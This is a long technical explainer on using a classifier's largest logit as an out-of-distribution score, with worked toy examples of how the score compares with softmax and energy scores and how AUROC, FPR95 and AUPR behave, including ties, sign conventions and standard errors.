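# The largest raw output of a classifier as an out-of-distribution score: zero outputs, overlapping classes and AUROC

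## From a classifier's raw outputs to a score for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input to a trained model belongs to the kind of data the model learned from. The models are mostly image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For every picture, the network computes one raw number per class, and the class with the largest number becomes the answer. A high largest number also suggests that the picture belongs to one of the listed classes, while a low one suggests that it may show something not on the list. Researchers call this largest number the max logit score (also MaxLogit or MLS). It takes almost no extra computation and no retraining, which is largely why researchers still compare newer and more elaborate methods against it.

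### A fixed list of answers

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. A good system would reject the picture, but an ordinary classifier labels it as some dish. Such a classifier is trained under what the paper calls the closed-world assumption, that every input will come from the same distribution as the training data.

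The network's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. The network gave its top digit an average probability of 91% for the noise, compared with 86% for real digits that it misread.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the classes and the kind of data on which the classifier trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift, where a new category appears (a bicycle, for a system that has never learned the concept), from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but the conditions change (the same system, used at night). An alarm is unhelpful when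 the classifier correctly recognises a bus in the dark, but useful for the bicycle, because any class the classifier chose would be wrong. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier still works, and that detection research concentrates on new classes. Most tests of the max logit score also use OOD inputs that belong to none of the trained classes.

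A test can unintentionally mix the two kinds of shift. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a common benchmark in which a network is trained on four classes, such as aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and then shown bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies from a different dataset. If the network's score drops, it is hard to know whether the new categories or some low-level difference between the two sets of images caused it.

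Open-set recognition is the version of the problem in which the system must both classify the known classes correctly and detect everything else. Vaze and colleagues set it up as follows. The training labels come from a set C of known classes. At test time, an image may come from C or from a set U of classes that the network has never seen. For each image, the model returns a probability distribution over the classes in C, conditional on the image belonging to C, and a separate score for whether it does belong to C. That condition explains much of the trouble with the noise. A 91% probability for a digit is the share the network gives that digit out of the ten, assuming the image is a digit. It doesn't measure whether the image is a digit, so a separate score is needed for that.

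### How the network arrives at a logit

It helps to think of a classifier as two parts. The first and much larger part turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z, which consists of the activations of the layer just before the output. The second part is a single linear layer. It holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k (a fixed number) for each class k, and it computes

logit for class k = w_k · z + b_k

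where the dot means that each feature is multiplied by the corresponding weight and the products are added up. The logit is thus a weighted tally of evidence. Features whose products with their weights are positive push it up, and features whose products are negative pull it down. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use exactly this split and write the largest logit as the sum of the supporting contributions minus the sum of the opposing ones. (They leave out the bias for simplicity.) Nothing confines a logit to a particular range. It can be negative, and the logits for one image need not add up to anything in particular.

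Whether the features can be negative depends on the network's design. Many networks use a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the widely used ResNet family, the feature vector comes after a ReLU, so its entries are never negative. Kim and colleagues contrast this with two newer designs, ViT and Swin, in which a normalisation step centres the features around zero, so many entries are negative.

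A toy classifier makes the arithmetic concrete. It has three classes, three features and no biases, and its features are non-negative, as in a ResNet. The weights are

- class A: (2, −1, −1)
- class B: (−1, 2, −1)
- class C: (−1, −1, 2)

The logit for each class is twice its characteristic feature minus the other two features. If A were "zebra", the first feature might respond to stripes. Suppose a clear image of an A has the feature vector (4, 0.5, 0.5). Its logit for A is 2 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 7, made up of 8 in favour and 1 against. Its logit for B is −4 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −3.5, and the logit for C is the same. The table adds three images that belong to none of the classes.

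| Image | Feature vector z | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image of an A | (4, 0.5, 0.5) | 7 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar, no feature responds | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, faint match with A | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, strong match with A | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Most classifiers do not stop at the logits. They pass them through the softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities:

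probability of class k = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

The results are positive and add up to one. For the faintly matching image, the logits 1, −0.5 and −0.5 become probabilities of about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. So the classifier gives class A a probability of 69%, even though the image barely resembles any of the three classes. The digit network had the same problem with noise.

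### The score and the threshold

The max logit score skips the softmax and takes the last column of the table as it stands:

max logit score = the largest value of w_k · z + b_k over all classes k

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. If an input's score is above the threshold, the system accepts the input and reports the class with the largest logit. Otherwise, it flags the input as unfamiliar, and what happens next depends on the application. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, the car warns the driver and hands over control.

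Kim and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. This is practical because it requires no unfamiliar images. With 1,000 held-out pictures of the known classes, one sorts them by score and places the threshold just above the 50 lowest. The system will then wrongly flag one familiar picture in twenty as unfamiliar.

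Suppose that in the toy classifier this puts the threshold at 5. The clear A image scores 7 and passes. The rule flags the unfamiliar images that score 0 and 1. But the unfamiliar image that strongly matches A scores 6, so it passes too, and the system reports it as an A. A threshold of 6.5 would catch it, but would also flag every genuine A, B or C that scores between 5 and 6.5. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the task as a yes-or-no classification with two kinds of error, flagging a familiar input and missing an unfamiliar one. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, counting ties as one half.

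### A minus sign to watch for

The score appears in two versions that differ in sign. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the score, uses the negative of the largest logit, so that a higher score means a more anomalous input. Vaze and colleagues omit the minus sign, so higher means more familiar. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists their method with the minus sign included.

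Later work is not uniform either. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) negates the score, citing the convention of treating OOD as the "positive" class, the one to be detected. Open-source Python libraries also differ. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* and TorchUncertainty's *MaxLogitCriterion* return the negated maximum. The function in samesame's *Logit outlier scores* returns the maximum unchanged, even though its documentation calls the result an "outlier score", which would lead most readers to expect large values for outliers. The clear A image would get −7 from pytorch-ood and 7 from samesame.

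The minus sign reverses the ranking of the inputs but adds no information. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC stays the same if one negates the scores and also swaps which group counts as positive. But if one negates the scores and still accepts everything above a threshold, the rule will favour the image in which no feature responds (0) over the clear image of an A (−7). The version without the minus sign is easier to follow alongside the logits, because a high score means that the input is familiar.

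### Where the score came from

Vaze and colleagues trace the formal statement of open-set recognition to work by Scheirer and others in 2013. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, made the first attempt at it with deep networks and found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat but left the problem unsolved. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose 2016 preprint appeared at a conference in 2017, nevertheless made that probability the standard baseline. They argued that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) may be misleading as a measure of confidence but still useful for ranking, since it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, and they supported this with tests on images, text and speech. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the max logit score in a 2019 preprint. They moved to logits because the softmax can spread its probability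 over many similar classes even when the image is familiar. They tested the new score on classifiers with thousands of classes, on photographs with several labels each, and on street scenes in which the detector had to mark the foreign object pixel by pixel, and on average it beat the softmax baseline in all three settings. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning only in 2022. By then Vaze and colleagues had adopted the score for open-set recognition, as part of a broader argument that networks that are better at telling known classes apart are also better at detecting unknown ones. Across the standard small benchmarks they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. Some of that correlation must come from the datasets, because handwritten digits are easier than everyday photographs both to classify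 and to tell apart from unknown classes, but among ResNets evaluated on the same ImageNet test it was 0.99 or higher. With longer training and stronger data augmentation, their plain classifier with the max logit score surpassed the best published results on four of six benchmarks. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a more complex method, still includes the max logit score among the simple baselines and reports that scores based on logits were the most consistent across network architectures in its tests.

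## How the AUROC of the score is read

Most comparisons between the max logit score and other scores use one number per test, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. Papers usually print it as a percentage, so 87.2 means 0.872. A small example shows that this area equals the probability of ranking a pair correctly, which is how AUROC was defined earlier.

### Sweeping the threshold

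Suppose five ID inputs have the scores 7, 6, 3, 2 and 0, and five OOD inputs have the scores 6, 1, 0.3, 0 and 0. We start with a threshold so high that the system accepts nothing, then lower it in steps and record the share of each group that the system accepts.

| Accept scores of at least | Share of ID accepted | Share of OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
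| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the ID share (vertical) against the OOD share (horizontal) and joins the points with straight lines. With a good score, the curve climbs steeply before it moves to the right. From 0 to 0.2 on the horizontal axis, the average height is 0.3, which contributes 0.06 to the area. From 0.2 to 0.6 the height is 0.8, which adds 0.32, and from 0.6 to 1 the average height is 0.9, which adds 0.36. The AUROC is the total area, 0.74.

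The AUROC can also be computed without the curve, by comparing every ID input with every OOD input, which makes 25 pairs. The ID input with score 7 is higher than all five OOD inputs. The one with score 6 is higher than four and ties with one. Those with scores 3 and 2 are each higher than four, and the one with score 0 ties with two and is lower than three. The ID input is therefore higher in 17 pairs and tied in 3. Counting each tie as one half gives 18.5 / 25, which is again 0.74.

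The area under the curve equals the share of pairs won because each OOD input takes up a strip of the plot one fifth wide, and the height of the strip is the share of ID inputs that score above it. When an ID and an OOD input have the same score, both pass the threshold at once, so the curve runs diagonally and cuts the rectangle for that pair in half. This is why a tie counts as half a win.

Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They scored each pair as 1, ½ or 0 and noted that the average is the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure of whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. This holds whatever the shapes of the two distributions. In their worked example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal".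 With only five ratings available, about one pair in ten was a tie. The average over pairs and the area under the empirical curve were both 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave an area of 0.911.

The treatment of ties can matter more than this. If every tie in the example with ten inputs counted as a win for the ID input, the AUROC would be 0.80, and if every tie counted as a loss, it would be 0.68. The usual rule counts each tie as half a win, which is the average result of breaking ties by coin toss. Under this rule, a broken network that gave every image a score of zero would have an AUROC of 0.5, whereas it would have 1.0 if ties counted as wins.

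### A pile of scores at zero

Ties become important when many inputs share the lowest possible score. In the toy classifier from the previous section that score is zero, because the three logits of any image add up to zero and the largest therefore can't be negative. (Other classifiers can have a largest logit below zero. The argument here needs only a shared minimum.)

Let p be the share of ID inputs that score exactly zero and q the share of OOD inputs that do. Every pair is then of one of four kinds:

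- The ID input scores above zero and the OOD input scores zero. This happens in (1 − p)q of the pairs, and the ID input always wins.
- Both score zero, in pq of the pairs. Each is a tie, worth one half.
- Both score above zero, in (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pairs. The ID input wins a fraction A′, the AUROC among the non-zero scores alone.
- The ID input scores zero and the OOD input scores above zero. The ID input always loses.

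Adding up the points gives

AUROC = (1 − p)q + pq/2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)A′

In the example, p is 0.2 and q is 0.4. Comparing the non-zero scores 7, 6, 3 and 2 with 6, 1 and 0.3 gives 9.5 points from 12 pairs, so A′ is about 0.79. The formula then gives 0.32 + 0.04 + 0.38 = 0.74, as before.

The formula also shows how much the zero scores can hide the quality of the rest of the ranking. If 90% of OOD inputs but only 5% of ID inputs score zero, the AUROC is about 0.93 even when the non-zero scores are worthless (A′ = 0.5), because all of the separation comes from whether the score is zero. If half of each group scores zero, the AUROC is only 0.60 even when the non-zero scores rank very well (A′ = 0.9). Because some ID inputs score zero, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − p(1 − q/2), even with perfect ranking among the non-zero scores. This limit is 0.84 in the earlier example.

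### High, middling and low values

An AUROC of 1 means that every ID input in the test scored higher than every OOD input, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score ranks pairs of ID and OOD inputs no better than a coin toss, but the score can still be informative. If all ID inputs scored 5, half the OOD inputs scored 0 and the other half 10, the AUROC would be 0.5, yet a rule that accepted only scores near 5 would make no mistakes.

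An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score higher than ID inputs. The first thing to check is the minus sign, because a sign error would turn the example's 0.74 into 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. But the result can be genuine, as when Hendrycks and colleagues measured values slightly below 0.5 on photographs of mammals.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation, such as multiplying them all by ten, adding a hundred or cubing them, leaves it unchanged. Rounding can change it by merging different values. Rounding the example's scores to whole numbers would turn the 0.3 into 0 and a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, raising the AUROC to 0.76. Softmax can also change the AUROC, because the largest probability depends on all the logits.

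Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of a score, it makes scores with different units easy to compare, but it can't be used to choose a threshold. A network whose logits are all ten times larger needs a threshold of 50 where the original needed 5, and both have the same AUROC. In their street-scene tests, Hendrycks and colleagues computed the metrics separately for each image to save memory and averaged the results. A high AUROC there means that foreign objects stand out from the rest of their own image, but one threshold may not work for all the images.

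The AUROC also depends on which two datasets are compared. For a network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Hendrycks and colleagues obtained AUROCs for the max logit score of 100% on one kind of random noise, 98% on another, 79% on computer-generated blobs, 87% on textures, and 77% and 83% on two collections of scenes. They report a mean of 87.2%, which would be about 82% without the noise and the blobs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread with a much stronger network and the best of 21 detection scores for each dataset. The AUROC was 99.8% on photographs of plants and 83.3% on the hardest of the older test sets. Some of those older sets contain images of the trained classes, which distorts the result.

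### FPR95 and its two meanings

Many papers also report the FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It describes a single operating point, whereas the AUROC averages over the whole curve. What the FPR95 measures depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as positive, and papers use both conventions.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs.

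With only five inputs in each group, 95% means all of them. Accepting all five ID inputs in the example requires a threshold of 0, which also accepts every OOD input, so the FPR95 with ID as positive is 100%. Flagging all five OOD inputs requires flagging every score up to and including 6, which also flags four of the five ID inputs, so the FPR95 with OOD as positive is 80%. The AUROC is 0.74 in both cases. Swapping the positive group (and the sign of the score) reflects the ROC curve about the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right corner. This leaves the area unchanged, but the FPR95 is then read from a different part of the original curve.

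Having many scores at zero also affects the conventions differently. With ID as positive, if more than 5% of ID inputs score zero, any threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept zeros, and therefore every input. The FPR95 then jumps to 100% unless the program breaks ties at random or interpolates along the diagonal part of the curve. With OOD as positive, zeros among the ID inputs cause false alarms but no such jump.

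A similar AUROC can go with quite different FPR95s. Rozumnyi and colleagues, who use the ID-as-positive version, built a test set from images that had been in ImageNet's own validation set by mistake and that belong to none of its thousand classes. On this set the best AUROC for their strongest classifier was 84.2%, slightly better than the 83.3% on the hardest older set. The best FPR95, though, was 65.0% compared with 48.2%. (They chose the best detection score separately for each metric and dataset, so these figures don't all describe one detector.)

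### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The AUROC and the FPR95 are both computed from proportions within the in-distribution and OOD groups separately. Neither therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are, although that matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond to the alarms.

Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 35%, with ID as the positive class, and 100 of its 10,000 inputs are OOD. At this threshold, it accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs and flags the other 495. It also accepts 35 of the OOD inputs and flags the other 65, so 65 of its 560 flags are correct, or about 12%. If half of the inputs were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 3,250 OOD and 250 ID inputs, and 93% of its flags would be correct.

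With OOD as the positive class, an FPR95 of 35% instead means that the system catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 3,465 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so fewer than 3% of the inputs it flags are OOD.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, depends on the base rate. The curve plots precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall, the share of OOD inputs that the system catches, as the threshold moves. In the example, the AUPR is about 0.69 when computed in steps with OOD as the positive class. If there were ten copies of every ID input, it would fall to about 0.19, while the AUROC would stay at 0.74.

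For the same reason, one can't interpret an AUPR without knowing the mix of ID and OOD inputs. A detector that guesses has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so guessing would give about 17% with OOD inputs as the positives. The AUPR also depends on which group is treated as positive, so *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports one AUPR for each choice.

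The AUPR also helps identify which group Hendrycks and colleagues treat as positive in the max logit paper. They define the FPR95 only as the false positive rate at 95% recall, without naming the positive group. But they describe the AUROC as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher score than an ordinary one, and their score is the negated maximum. In one of their street-scene datasets, anomalies cover 0.83% of the image on average, and the max logit score has an AUPR of 5.4%. If ordinary pixels were positive, random guessing would give an AUPR of about 99%. So OOD is the positive group for the AUPR, and almost certainly for the FPR95 too. Their average FPR95 of 35.8% for the max logit score on ImageNet would then be a rate of false alarms on familiar images, which is not directly comparable with the figures of Rozumnyi and colleagues.

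The same street-scene result has an AUPR of 5.4% and an AUROC of 92.6%. The AUROC is high because an anomalous pixel usually gets a more suspicious score than an ordinary one. But ordinary pixels are so numerous that the small fraction with suspicious scores still far outnumbers the anomalies, which keeps the AUPR low.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank two test sets in opposite orders of difficulty. The ImageNet network's max logit score had a lower AUROC on the blobs than on textures (79% versus 87%) but a better FPR95 (32% versus 56%). One would expect this if the blobs' scores bunched together while a minority of textures scored very high. Detecting 95% of the textures would then require a threshold so high that many familiar images would also score below it.

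### Objections to the AUROC, and reasons to keep it

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the AUROC can mislead when the two groups have different base rates, as the 12% in the example above illustrates. This is a good reason to report precision at a realistic base rate next to the AUROC, but a weak reason to drop the AUROC. The base rate in a benchmark usually depends on how many images somebody happened to collect, and a measure that changed with it would be harder to compare between papers.

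A deeper objection is that the score under test and the OOD set together determine which thresholds the AUROC averages over and how much each counts. One way to compute the AUROC is to put the threshold at the score of each OOD input in turn and average the share of ID inputs above it. In the example the shares are 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 (with ties again counting one half), and their mean is 0.74. A user who would never tolerate more than 5% false alarms has no interest in most of these thresholds. Two detectors can have equal AUROCs even though one is much better in the region this user needs.

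In the AUROC's defence, the average has a sensible meaning for someone who doesn't yet know the threshold. Suppose one picks a threshold at random, using the score of a random ID input half the time and of a random OOD input the other half. The expected value of the two error rates, averaged with equal weight, is then 0.75 − AUROC/2, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected error under this rule. But the rule would be strange to deploy, since even a perfect ranking has an expected error of 25%, entirely because of badly placed thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues make the more modest claim that the AUROC and the AUPR are useful when the cutoff isn't obvious in advance, or for representing performance over several cutoffs. That seems right for research on general-purpose scores, but much less so for a system where it is known how bad each kind of error is.

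Another complaint is that the AUROC ignores the size of the gap between the groups. ID scores of 5.01 and OOD scores of 5.00 give a perfect 1.0, as do scores of 100 and 0, although a small disturbance could reverse the first ranking. One remedy is to rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and average the two error rates over evenly spaced thresholds. With ID as positive, the average share of OOD inputs accepted is then the mean OOD score, and the average share of ID inputs rejected is 1 minus the mean ID score, so the measure rewards a large gap between the means. Logits have no fixed range, so using this measure with the max logit score requires choosing a rescaling. A single extreme value can squeeze all the others together, and an increasing transformation can change the result even if it changes no decision at matched thresholds.

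A less drastic option is to measure the area only under the part of the curve where error rates are tolerable, but this requires agreement on what is tolerable. Most papers report the AUROC together with an FPR95. These give the average over the curve and one fixed point on it, provided that the paper also specifies which group is positive.

### How much of a difference is noise

Any AUROC from a test is an estimate from a finite sample. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC, m ID inputs and n OOD inputs, it reads

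SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random ID inputs both outscore one random OOD input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random ID input outscores two random OOD inputs. They are needed because the pairs of ID and OOD inputs aren't independent, since a single OOD input with an unusually high score can outscore many ID inputs.

For the ten inputs of the example, Q₁ is 0.60 and Q₂ is about 0.63, with ties handled as Hanley and McNeil do. The standard error is 0.17. A rough 95% interval is 0.74 plus or minus about twice that, which includes 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, so ten inputs are too few to rule out guessing. With the same A, Q₁ and Q₂ but 48,365 ID and 655 OOD images, the numbers that Rozumnyi and colleagues use, the standard error would be about 0.009. Adding more ID images would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of it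 comes from the 655 OOD images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues use a simpler calculation for the FPR95 with ID as positive. Once the threshold is fixed, each OOD image either passes or doesn't, so the standard error is at most 1/(2√n). With 655 OOD images, this is 1.95 percentage points, or a 95% interval of at most 3.9 points either way. The calculation leaves out uncertainty in the threshold, but that uncertainty is small with so many ID images.

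Two scores tested on the same images share some of their errors. For example, the max logit and the softmax probability are both likely to misrank an OOD image that looks familiar. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this correlation, which lowers the standard error of the difference. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.016 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.010, compared with 0.023 for independent test sets. Overlapping error bars on two published AUROCs therefore don't show that the scores perform equally well.

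These formulas account for the chance variation from drawing images from a given source, but not for the choice of source or for the fact that fifty pictures of one species carry less information than pictures of fifty species. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the datasets they compared. The standard deviation of the FPR95 between subsets of one dataset was 1.4 to 1.8 points, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points.

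## Why use the raw maximum instead of the softmax probability

The max logit score and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) are computed from the same logits and for the same class. They can rank two images in opposite orders because the MSP also depends on how close the other logits are to the largest one.

### One formula for three scores

Write M for the largest logit. The MSP is exp(M) divided by the sum of exp(logit j) over all classes, and taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

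log MSP = M − log(sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j)

The term after the minus sign is the energy score, which is also widely used as an out-of-distribution score. Higher values again mean a more familiar input. Log MSP is therefore the max logit minus the energy score. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the AUROC.

One can go a step further and factor exp(M) out of the sum. The energy score is then M + R, where

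R = log(sum of exp(logit j − M) over all classes j)

R measures how much competition the top class has. It is close to 0 when every other logit is far below M, and log 2 (about 0.69) when one other class ties with the top class and the rest are far below. If all K classes tie, it reaches its maximum of log K. The three scores are now easy to compare:

- log MSP is −R
- the max logit is M
- the energy score is M + R

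Competition from other classes lowers the MSP, leaves the max logit unchanged and slightly raises the energy score.

Since R is between 0 and log K, the energy score is between M and M + log K. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives this bound and describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. Log K is 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. If the max logits of two images differ by more than log K, the energy score ranks the images in the same order as the max logit does.

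The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Adding 10 to every logit of an image raises the max logit and the energy score by 10 but leaves the MSP unchanged.

The toy classifier with three classes shows how the softmax probability can go wrong. This table adds one image, a familiar one with strong features of both A and B.

| Image | Feature vector z | Logits | Max logit | Energy score | MSP |
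|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image of an A | (4, 0.5, 0.5) | 7, −3.5, −3.5 | 7 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Familiar, between A and B | (3, 3, 0) | 3, 3, −6 | 3 | 3.69 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, faint match with A | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar, strong match with A | (3, 0, 0) | 6, −3, −3 | 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

If A and B were two breeds of dog, the image between them would be a dog that could belong to either. Its features strongly indicate a known class but don't distinguish A from B. Its MSP is 0.50, below the 0.69 of the unfamiliar image that barely resembles an A. The max logit ranks the two correctly, 3 against 1, and so does the energy score. Doubling the ambiguous dog's features to (6, 6, 0) would double its max logit, but its MSP would stay at 0.50. None of the three scores helps detect the unfamiliar image that strongly matches A.

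Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training doesn't directly constrain the level of the logits. The level can still help with detection if it differs between familiar and unfamiliar images, which has to be tested. A shift shared by all images wouldn't affect their ranking.

### Many similar classes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cases like the ambiguous dog, which might look contrived with three classes, are common in large datasets. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and the softmax can split its probability among several of them even when the photograph plainly shows a dog.

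Suppose a dog photograph gets a logit of 10 for each of ten similar breeds and −3 for each of the other 990 classes. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.10. An unfamiliar image with a single logit of 4 and −3 for every other class has an MSP of 0.52, so the MSP ranks it as more familiar than the dog. The max logits (10 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar image) and the energy scores (12.3 and 4.6) both rank the dog as more familiar.

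A similar class can lower the maximum softmax probability but not the maximum logit, because logits aren't normalised. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this lack of normalisation that the number of classes doesn't affect logits. That is slightly too strong, because adding classes can raise the maximum, for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

If the explanation is right, the choice of score should matter little when the classes are few and distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog. The average AUROC was 90.08% for the MSP and 90.22% for the max logit.

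### The tests that established the score

The results in this table come from the paper that introduced the score, whose final version appeared in 2022. They made the max logit a standard baseline, but they are now dated, and results on more recent networks have been less favourable. All values are AUROCs in percent.

| Training data | Labels | MSP | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one per photograph | 84.6 | 87.2 |
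| Places365 | one per photograph | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | several per photograph | 74.2 | 90.9 |
| COCO | several per photograph | 70.7 | 90.3 |
| StreetHazards | one per pixel | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| BDD-Anomaly | one per pixel | 87.7 | 92.6 |

For the first two rows, Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The unfamiliar inputs were noise, blobs, textures and scenes, as in the previous section.

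The size of the ImageNet gain is uncertain. The MSP averages 84.6% in the paper's main table and 85.2% in the appendix, but the six individual results in the appendix average about 83.8%. The max logit's gain is between 2 and 3.5 points, depending on which figure is right. It showed no gain on Gaussian noise, lost one point on blobs, and gained seven on textures.

On Places365 the gain is nearly ten points, and more than half of it comes from the blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On Places69, photographs of scene types that Places365 doesn't include, it rose only from 61% to 64%. This is the most realistic of the five tests on that network, and neither score did well on it. (In a separate test with photographs of unfamiliar species, the max logit also had the higher average.)

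Hendrycks and colleagues checked their explanation with another score, KL matching. For each class, they averaged the softmax probabilities over the validation images that the network assigned to it, which gave a template of how the network usually spreads its probability for that class. A test image counts as familiar if its probabilities are close to one of the templates. An ambiguous image of a dog can therefore count as familiar, because ambiguity is normal for its breed. KL matching did at least as well as the max logit, reaching 88.7% on ImageNet and 85.8% on Places365, but they preferred the max logit because it needs no validation images.

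The result supports the idea that the MSP performs poorly because of similar classes. But the templates use only softmax probabilities, so correcting the problem doesn't require the level of the logits.

#### Photographs with several labels

The largest gains came from networks that can give several labels to one photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101 with two new ones and trained the network on PASCAL VOC or COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. They took the unfamiliar inputs from 20 classes, including dolphins, raccoons, sunflowers and croissants, that are absent from both collections and from the thousand ImageNet classes.

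Such a network uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax. The sigmoid turns each logit separately into a probability between 0 and 1, so "person", "dog" and "car" can all be likely at once. Applying a softmax to these logits afterwards forces the probabilities to sum to 1, a constraint the network wasn't trained with. If three objects get equally high logits, the MSP can't exceed one third, so the more known objects a photograph contains, the lower its MSP and the less familiar it appears.

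The gains of 17 and 20 points therefore mostly show that the softmax is unsuited to this kind of network, not that logits are better than probabilities in general. The largest sigmoid probability would have had the same AUROC as the max logit, because the sigmoid preserves order (apart from rounding at extreme values).

The average of all the logits did much worse than the maximum, with AUROCs of 47.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.5% on COCO, so the overall level of the logits carried almost no information about whether an input was out-of-distribution. Isolation forest and local outlier factor, two classical anomaly detectors that work on the features, also did much worse than the maximum, with AUROCs of 70.2% or less.

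#### Foreign objects in street scenes

The last two rows concern networks that assign a class to every pixel. StreetHazards consists of simulated driving scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on three virtual towns with twelve classes, such as road, vehicle and building. They tested on two other towns, where they placed 250 different foreign objects rendered with the correct lighting. For BDD-Anomaly, which consists of real driving photographs, they removed all images with motorcycles, bicycles or trains from the training data and treated those objects as anomalies in the test.

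The max logit improves AUROC over the softmax probability by only 1.6 points on StreetHazards, but by 4.9 points on BDD-Anomaly. It also beat four or five alternatives on each dataset, including an autoencoder, which marks the pixels it reconstructs badly, and dropout, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Dropout was the closest competitor on BDD-Anomaly, at 90.8%.

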